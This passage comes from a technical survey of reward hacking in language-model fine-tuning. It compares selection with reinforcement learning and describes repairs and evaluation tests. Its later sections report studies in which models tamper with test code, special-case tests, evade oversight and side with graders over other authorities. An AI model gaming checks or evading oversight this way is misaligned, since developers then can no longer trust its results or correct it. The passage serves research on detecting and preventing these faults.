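$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

With the same reward model and number of candidates, RLOO consistently reached a higher reward than RAFT, because it learns from every candidate while RAFT learns only from the best. But success was measured by the reward itself, so this result shows that RLOO optimises the proxy more efficiently, which is desirable only while the proxy is accurate.

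*GRAM* (2025) used the same kinds of reward model for best-of-N and for PPO, and found that PPO tended to exploit them more. This fits the fact that best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely. Reinforcement learning's advantage under a verifier may therefore shrink or reverse under a learned reward model, but none of these experiments repeats Chaudhry's controls with a learned reward and an independent measure of quality.

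### The theoretical case for reinforcement learning

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start by asking why training a policy on a reward model's scores usually works better than training it directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. The reward model is itself learned from preference pairs, and new samples from the policy come with no new human judgments, so the scores can't add information about people's preferences.

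Fitting a policy directly to preference data provably gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then training a policy against it, if two ideal conditions hold. The policy and the reward model must be able to express the same scores, and both stages of training must reach their exact optimum. The results match because Bradley-Terry training depends only on the gaps between scores, and the optimal policy's implicit scores have the same gaps as the reward model's scores, as in the derivation of DPO.

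Experiments did not support this. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares both routes on summarisation, using the same preference pairs, starting model and DPO loss. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO on the original pairs won 49.7% of comparisons with human summaries, judged by GPT-4o, and a second pass over the pairs raised this to 52.2%. The other route won 56.1%. It trained a reward model on the pairs, sampled 25 candidates per prompt from the starting model, and applied DPO to the best and worst of them.

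The researchers explain this by arguing that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns more from the same pairs than the policy would. Training the policy against that reward model then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In support, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy nearly as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did.

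If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should disappear when recognising a good answer is as hard as producing one. The researchers tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, fresh samples ranked by the reward model raised the DPO model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the true reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the score went from 0.354 to 0.352. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first could also have another explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the original pairs may already have covered most of the useful comparisons.

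These experiments support training a reward model on preference data and then applying it to the policy's own samples, as best-of-N, RAFT and PPO all do. They don't favour reinforcement learning over selection, despite the paper's subtitle, *The Value of Reinforcement Learning in Fine-Tuning*, because sampling 25 candidates, ranking them and training on the best and worst is a form of selection with a contrastive loss.

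The hypothesis also can't explain Chaudhry's results. GRPO and RFT used the same verifier, so neither had to learn how to recognise a correct answer, and GRPO still did better. The argument about information is more relevant here. GRPO used every candidate, while RFT on the mixed problems discarded nearly 60% of them, including every failure, and so lost the verifier's judgments of what doesn't work.

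### Adding penalties as faults appear

The rival approach is to keep optimising the reward directly and repair its errors. Baldo and colleagues, whose counselling model learned to open most replies with "Okay", tested a method called Dynalize that adds penalties during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for faults that the reward model seems to reward.
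2. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, worded so that a judge can check it on a single response.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.

The method drops a penalty from the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it. It found 20 faults in counselling, such as asking several questions at once, and 15 in creative writing, such as ending every story with a sentimental epilogue. The table gives benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

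| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Writing, best | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the decline, so they did more than stopping early could have. The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the comparison. But the lead was at least as large when two other models judged the counselling conversations.

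The method can only correct a habit after it has appeared. "Okay" spread as quickly as before until a penalty was added for it, and both benchmark scores still fell somewhat after their peak. The penalty also has to be larger than the error it corrects. If the reward model overrates a habit by 0.8 points, subtracting 0.5 still leaves a reward of 0.3 for continuing it.

Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the known faults, added to the original 30,000, did not stop the reward hacking. The policy mostly found different faults to exploit. This is a good argument for making corrections during training, at least when the developer can't anticipate which faults the policy will find.

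### Discounting advantages that could easily change sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the sign of each advantage, because training makes a bad response more likely if its advantage is positive. Its method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

Most reward models compute the score from a list of internal features $h$ as $r = w\cdot h + b$. A response's advantage over its group is then $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. Changing the weights $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change this advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

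$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

and the method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first lies at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the second at a distance of 5. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage falls to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5.

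The second response shows that SignCert-PO can reverse an update as well as weaken it. Ono and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ so that the update is reversed for a fixed share of responses, 40% in one set of experiments. The rule would also change an unusual response's advantage from −0.5 to +0.5, so the policy would learn to repeat a response that the reward model scored poorly.

Ono and colleagues tested the method against a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used a more capable model's preferences as the ground truth, much as Gao and colleagues had. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries and against reference answers to general instructions.

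| Task and model | Before training | GRPO variant | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

The gains are largest where ordinary training did worst. On instructions, the GRPO variant left both models worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved both. On summaries, SignCert-PO added little to the two Qwen models, and another method reached 78.3% with the smaller one. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because the true reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. The researchers used the true win rate to choose settings for every method, so a developer without that measure might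 see smaller gains.

Neither repair has been tested directly against selection. Baldo and colleagues compared theirs only with unrepaired reinforcement learning, and Ono and colleagues' main baselines were all reinforcement learning methods. Some repairs would also improve selection. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), rejection sampling on film reviews with 16 candidates won 28.4% of comparisons with human text using an ordinary reward model, and 38.2% using one that adversarial training had made more cautious. With 128 candidates, the win rate rose less, from 34.2% to 36.8%. A developer could likewise subtract Dynalize's penalties before choosing the best of N candidates.

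### Samples, memory and tuning

The practical case for selection was strongest against PPO, which needs a critic, an extra network that predicts future reward. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on eight 48-gigabyte processors. RLOO and GRPO use less memory because they need no critic, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out for RLOO. Selection has therefore lost much of its memory advantage, although RFT can still sample, score and train separately.

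PPO was also hard to tune. When Mukobi and colleagues searched for good settings, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, while 85% of SuperHF runs increased it. They spent months getting PPO to work acceptably. With good settings, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds, but each SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run because it generated more candidates.

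In Chaudhry's records for the mixed problems, the chosen RFT run took 7.0 processor-hours to train and GRPO took 27.1. But trying the eight other RFT settings took another 22.1 hours, which brought RFT's total to 29.1, not counting the time spent generating the candidates. On the easy problems, the chosen RFT run alone took longer than GRPO, 21.3 hours against 15.5, because it made eight passes over nearly 14,000 kept responses. GRPO's single recipe came from earlier work on the same task, but a developer starting on a new task might have to search for one.

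The two repairs need very different amounts of compute. Dynalize runs a 35-billion-parameter judge on every response, and a larger model proposes penalties in the background. SignCert-PO uses features that the reward model has already computed, and each training step with Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds, the same as with the unmodified method.

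## Testing for reward hacking and for generalisation

A higher reward-model score is weak evidence that a model learned the intended behaviour. The tests below compare the trained model with the reference model on prompts kept out of training. Each test misses some failures, but another can catch some of those.

### Proxy reward against an independent measure

The developer generates responses to the same held-out prompts at several values of N, or from several checkpoints, including early ones. The developer then scores all the responses with the reward model and with a measure that played no part in selection, such as human comparisons or an answer key. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the other measure falls, as accuracy did at large N with the OASST reward model, selection has begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

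The table applies this test to the earlier example, in which the reward model ranks the 5% of replies that open with "Okay" above all others. Suppose those replies are on average one standard deviation worse than the rest. Among the other replies, quality and noise contribute equally to the variance of the score. Among "Okay" replies, the score is unrelated to quality. A second reward model makes independent errors but also overrates "Okay" by three standard deviations of quality.

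| N | Proxy win rate | Second reward model | "Okay" replies | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.10 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.96 | 19% | 0.41 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.67 | 56% | −0.01 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 1.99 | 96% | −0.90 |

True quality rises up to about five candidates and then falls, so a developer who tested only N = 1 and N = 16 would conclude that selection made almost no difference.

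Small tests can also miss a decline. A win rate from 400 human comparisons has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so two checkpoints have to differ by about 7 points before the difference is clear. Human raters may share the reward model's weaknesses, since it was trained on the preferences of people like them.

One way around this is to test the procedure on a task where the true reward is easy to compute. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the code that tests its answer. Passing the tests is the proxy reward, and mathematical correctness is the true reward. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples contained tampering. A developer could try a planned filter in such an environment to see how many bad examples get through, although a filter that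 works on arithmetic may not work on counselling replies.

### A reward model that took no part in selection

Scoring with a second reward model is much cheaper than human comparison, but the table shows how it can fail. The second model's score rises at every step because it shares the preference for "Okay". Without that preference, its average score would follow the last column.

Two reward models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same comparisons or started from the same language model. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward based on an AI judge's ratings similarly inherits the judge's blind spots, and that repeatedly updating the policy and the evaluator together can stabilise those blind spots instead of removing them.

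A developer can check whether two reward models share errors by testing both on pairs where the better response is known. If each model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model adds little. Some of the overlap may come from pairs that are hard for any judge, so it helps to read them. The test should also include responses from the trained policy, because two reward models can make different errors on ordinary text and still share one that appears only under optimisation.

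### Length, hedging and formatting

Simple counts often reveal a problem sooner than a quality score does. In the table, the rate of "Okay" rises from 5% at N = 1 to 19% at N = 4, while true quality is still improving. Sampling 100 replies at each N would usually be enough to detect that rise.

Evaluators need to compare responses within groups of similar length, because longer answers can raise the average score without being any better than before. Suppose a judge gives long answers an average of 7 and short ones 5, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 30% to 60%, the average score rises from 5.6 to 6.2 although neither group has improved. Comparing long answers with long ones and short with short removes this effect, but it can also hide a real gain if some questions needed longer answers.

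Hedging is useful when it marks the answers that are likely to be wrong. The developer should count words such as "possibly" separately in correct and incorrect answers. If hedging rises equally in both, as it might in a policy like the one that learned to hedge its riddle answers, the increase doesn't help readers identify wrong answers.

A control run is more informative about formatting than a count. Chaudhry's control run with a reward for format alone raised sampled accuracy more than RFT did. It also raised the share of sampled responses with an explicit answer line from 77% to 99%. Another control, with random rewards, lowered accuracy on the most likely answer from 67.3% to 47.7%, so training changed accuracy even without a useful signal. Each control was a single run. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of defences against reward hacking, uses a different control, a model trained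 in an environment without the loophole. A model trained with a good defence should hack no more than this control and perform at least as well.

Counting can only reveal habits that someone thought to count. Ranking every word and opening phrase by its change in frequency can reveal others, and would probably have revealed "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories without anyone expecting it. This ranking would not reveal a false claim expressed in ordinary words.

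### New kinds of prompt and new exploits

A random split of the prompts tests whether the model learned the training task, but the test prompts share the training set's topics, format and loopholes. To test generalisation, the developer has to hold out whole categories, such as a language, a subject or a type of exploit.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests whether reward hacking generalises, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Fine-tuning on some exploits made models in the GPT-OSS family hack more on exploits they had not seen. Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. Finding no reward hacking in one model family therefore doesn't rule it out in another trained on the same data.

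Reward hacking learned in low-harm settings can also spread to more serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that caused minor harm raised successful hacking on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the generalisation was narrower than the harm and oversight labels suggest.

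OpenAI has tested more directly whether a model follows its grader. The researchers train one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward a feature, such as list comprehensions in code, while another authority, such as EU law, demands the opposite. A second copy reads documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{feature}\mid\text{grader wants it}) - P(\text{feature}\mid\text{grader opposes it})$$

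with the other authority always on the opposite side. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points. A model that obeyed the law would have a negative gap. At successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run of o3, the model sided with the grader more and more. Applying the test to models trained by selection would show whether they acquire the same tendency.

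Results on new prompts can also depend on something other than the ability being tested. On Chaudhry's harder problems, so many of GRPO's responses hit the length limit that the comparison was inconclusive. Developers should report how often responses are cut off and, if the rate differs between models, rerun the test with a higher limit.

### Variety

Accuracy on one attempt can rise while the model loses other ways of solving a problem. If $c$ of $n$ sampled attempts are correct, the chance that a random set of $k$ attempts includes a correct one is

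$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers among 64 attempts, pass@16 is 44%. A fall in pass@k after training suggests that the model has stopped finding solutions it used to find.

The order of training examples alone can cause such a fall. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) collected successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and fine-tuned models on them, either in the order they were generated or shuffled. Models trained in the original order learned more during training but also forgot more. They ended with lower pass@64 than models trained on shuffled examples in all six settings, and usually with lower single-attempt accuracy. This is a reason to try mixing examples from different rounds when running several rounds of RFT.

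Pass@k overstates ability when guessing is easy. On questions with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. For open-ended writing, developers can instead group responses by meaning and count the groups, but a model can raise that count by writing irrelevant replies.

### Reading samples

Reading responses can reveal problems that the planned metrics miss. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in Chinese. Its accuracy on Chinese questions rose from 38.9% to 61.3%, but the share of those questions it answered in Chinese fell from 91.4% to zero.

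Whether the result was a success depends on what the user needs, though judged by accuracy alone it would have looked like one. A student who asks in Chinese probably wants an explanation in Chinese, but someone who needs only the number may not care. Instructing the model to answer in the language of the question restored nearly all the Chinese but lowered average accuracy across six languages from 61.3% to 53.7%.

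Reviewers should read random samples as well as the highest-scoring ones, without knowing which model wrote them. A habit that appears in 1% of responses has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random samples, and reviewers need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They should also read the reasoning that precedes the answers, even when every answer is correct.

### Honest answers that teach hacking

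The reason is an experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to hack from examples that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of them incorrect, so that a program could pass every test only by treating a particular input as a special case. The procedure had three steps:

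1. The model answered with a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even by special-casing. It did so in 28% of responses.
2. The researchers used best-of-10 sampling to select honest solutions, then removed any remaining hacks. An AI judge labelled the solutions, and a manual check caught two or three more hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

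On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more than the original. A control model, trained on the honest responses with the system prompt left in, hacked less. The selected responses were good, but removing the system prompt changed what the model learned from them.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. In the selected responses, Azarbal and colleagues found that 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% identified one as incorrect. A response consists of reasoning $z$ and an answer $a$, and fine-tuning raises the probability of both:

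$$\log\pi(z,a\mid x) = \log\pi(z\mid x) + \log\pi(a\mid z,x)$$

The filter checked only $a$. Suppose the original model reasons about satisfying the tests in 10% of its responses, and hacks in 40% of those and 2% of the others. Its overall hack rate is 5.8%. Training on honest answers might halve the hack rate in both groups, to 20% and 1%, while making reasoning about the tests appear in half of all responses. The overall rate would then rise to 10.5%.

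The same arithmetic explains why the effect depends on how the model behaved before training. If a model already thinks about the tests in 90% of responses and hacks in 70% of those, the same training would lower its hack rate. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's responses, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates. In every case, the model trained without the system prompt still hacked more than the one trained with it.

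These results also count against subliminal learning as the only explanation. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which should mostly work between copies of the same model. It may still have contributed, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

One reader of the post suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. The manual check makes this less likely, as does an earlier multiple-choice version of the experiment, which showed the same effect without a judge. Another reader objected to the comparison in which honest examples without the prompt caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. The ordinary training kept the system prompt, so that model could learn to hack only when told to. This objection seems right, and the comparison with the honest control is more informative.

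Others saw the result as prompt distillation, a known technique in which training on a prompted model's responses without the prompt makes the prompted behaviour permanent. The new finding is that the behaviour survived a filter designed to remove it. Commenters also suggested training on the answers without the reasoning to show how much the reasoning matters. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. Turner takes the result as support for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. One reply pointed out that the experiment shows this only for reasoning the model writes down, and that hidden computation may behave differently.

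The researchers tested this mechanism only on this coding task, and they do not think it explains reward hacking in current frontier models. It matters for RFT because developers often generate candidates with a special prompt, then leave that prompt out of the training data. They can test for the problem by training a control with the prompt included, and reduce it by filtering candidates on their reasoning as well as their answers. The earlier study *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that models could begin to game a task just by reflecting on repeated attempts, so candidates produced that way need the same scrutiny.

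### Correlation and cause

Some alignment researchers expect filtering to be safer than reinforcement learning, even when both use the same flawed score. In ordinary text, answers that sound well reasoned tend to be right. Filtering for the most persuasive of several answers therefore tends to select true ones. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and may make its answers more persuasive without making them more likely to be true.

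A small example shows the difference. Let three parts of a model contribute independent, normally distributed amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$ to each answer, with means of 1, 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1. The first part makes answers both true and persuasive, the second only true and the third only persuasive. With equal weights,

$$\text{truth} = \tfrac13(a+b), \qquad \text{persuasiveness} = \tfrac13(a+c)$$

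The reward model measures only persuasiveness. The table compares three ways of raising it from 1 to 2.

| Method | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best of about 35 samples | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning that can only change the three weights | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Exact KL-regularised optimum, β = 0.22 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

Filtering makes the answers truer because a high score partly reflects a high $a$. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty puts all the weight on the third part, which produces the most persuasiveness. The answers then lose all their truth.

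The main objection, shown in the last row, is that the optimum of the usual objective also reweights the reference model's own answers, so it keeps the correlation and does exactly as well as filtering. Anil and colleagues' lemma on acceptance rules shows that a filter that accepts each sample with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward, matches that optimum exactly. Any difference must therefore come from a missing or weak penalty, or from training that fails to reach the optimum. In the example, no setting of the three weights can reproduce the last row. Large networks are far more flexible, but nobody knows how closely real training approaches the optimum.

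Experiments also give the argument limited support. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores under filtering and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning moved further from the reference model for the same proxy score. Filtering may also look safer because people seldom filter hard enough to reach the scores that reinforcement learning does.

Filtering has a clear advantage when a few scores are wildly wrong. Suppose a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one nonsensical sentence scores 100,000. Accepting any sentence above 99 returns the nonsense about once in 10,000 responses. The KL-regularised optimum would need a $\beta$ of about 7,200 to limit the nonsense to half of all responses. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence would be only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the training would achieve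 almost nothing useful.

The argument applies best to filtering at inference time, which leaves the weights unchanged. RFT changes the weights, and Azarbal and colleagues' experiment shows that it can strengthen a correlated behaviour that the filter does not check for.

### Comparisons outside the training distribution

Several studies compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks or inputs unlike the training data. However, the fine-tuning data in these studies often come from people or a stronger model, and fine-tuning on responses selected from the model's own output behaves differently.

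In their cross-lingual study, Huang and colleagues trained on German problems and tested school mathematics in ten languages. Fine-tuning on supplied solutions averaged 46.3%, RFT 66.8% and GRPO 71.5%. RFT thus achieved about four-fifths of GRPO's gain over fine-tuning on supplied solutions. However, the RFT samples came from the model that GRPO had already trained, so the comparison doesn't test whether RFT could replace GRPO.

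Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that much of reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes from ignoring some prompts. They sampled eight answers per image from a vision-language model and called the image easy if all were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They fine-tuned the model on the correct labels for equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on ordinary photographs like those in training, on artistic renditions, and on natural photographs chosen to be difficult.

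| Training images | Ordinary | Artistic | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Hard examples helped as much as medium ones on familiar images but greatly reduced performance on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on images from the training distribution would not have revealed this. With the hard examples removed, supervised fine-tuning generalised better than GRPO.

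RFT with eight candidates would drop these hard examples automatically, so it may avoid this harm. But the experiment selected prompts and used supplied labels, so it doesn't measure how well RFT generalises.

Training can also damage abilities that the new task doesn't use. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. Fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain on the target task. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch prevented much of the forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

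*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) similarly found that GRPO's use of fresh samples mattered more than its learning from wrong answers. On science questions, training only on fresh correct answers, which is RFT with constant resampling, behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers but took all its data from other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

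They explain this by how far each method moves the model. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are correct. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big) + \ln\tfrac1p$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ keeps the reference model's correct responses in their original proportions, as rejection sampling does. The target of selection with a verifier is therefore the always-correct policy closest to the reference model.

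This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that training on the original model's correct answers causes forgetting. The probable explanation is that fine-tuning fits a limited set of sampled answers, not the whole distribution they came from, so repeated passes at a high learning rate can teach the model the accidental wording of those samples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this with a simple mathematical model in which fitting the style of entirely correct examples disturbs earlier predictions.

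Measuring how far a model has moved from the original may also help a developer detect forgetting without rerunning every old benchmark. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the original model's responses, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. It can't replace the old benchmarks, because it measures how much the model changed on one task, not which abilities it lost. It is also a poor test for reward hacking, since a policy can stay close to the original model while exploiting a rare response that the reward model hugely overrates.
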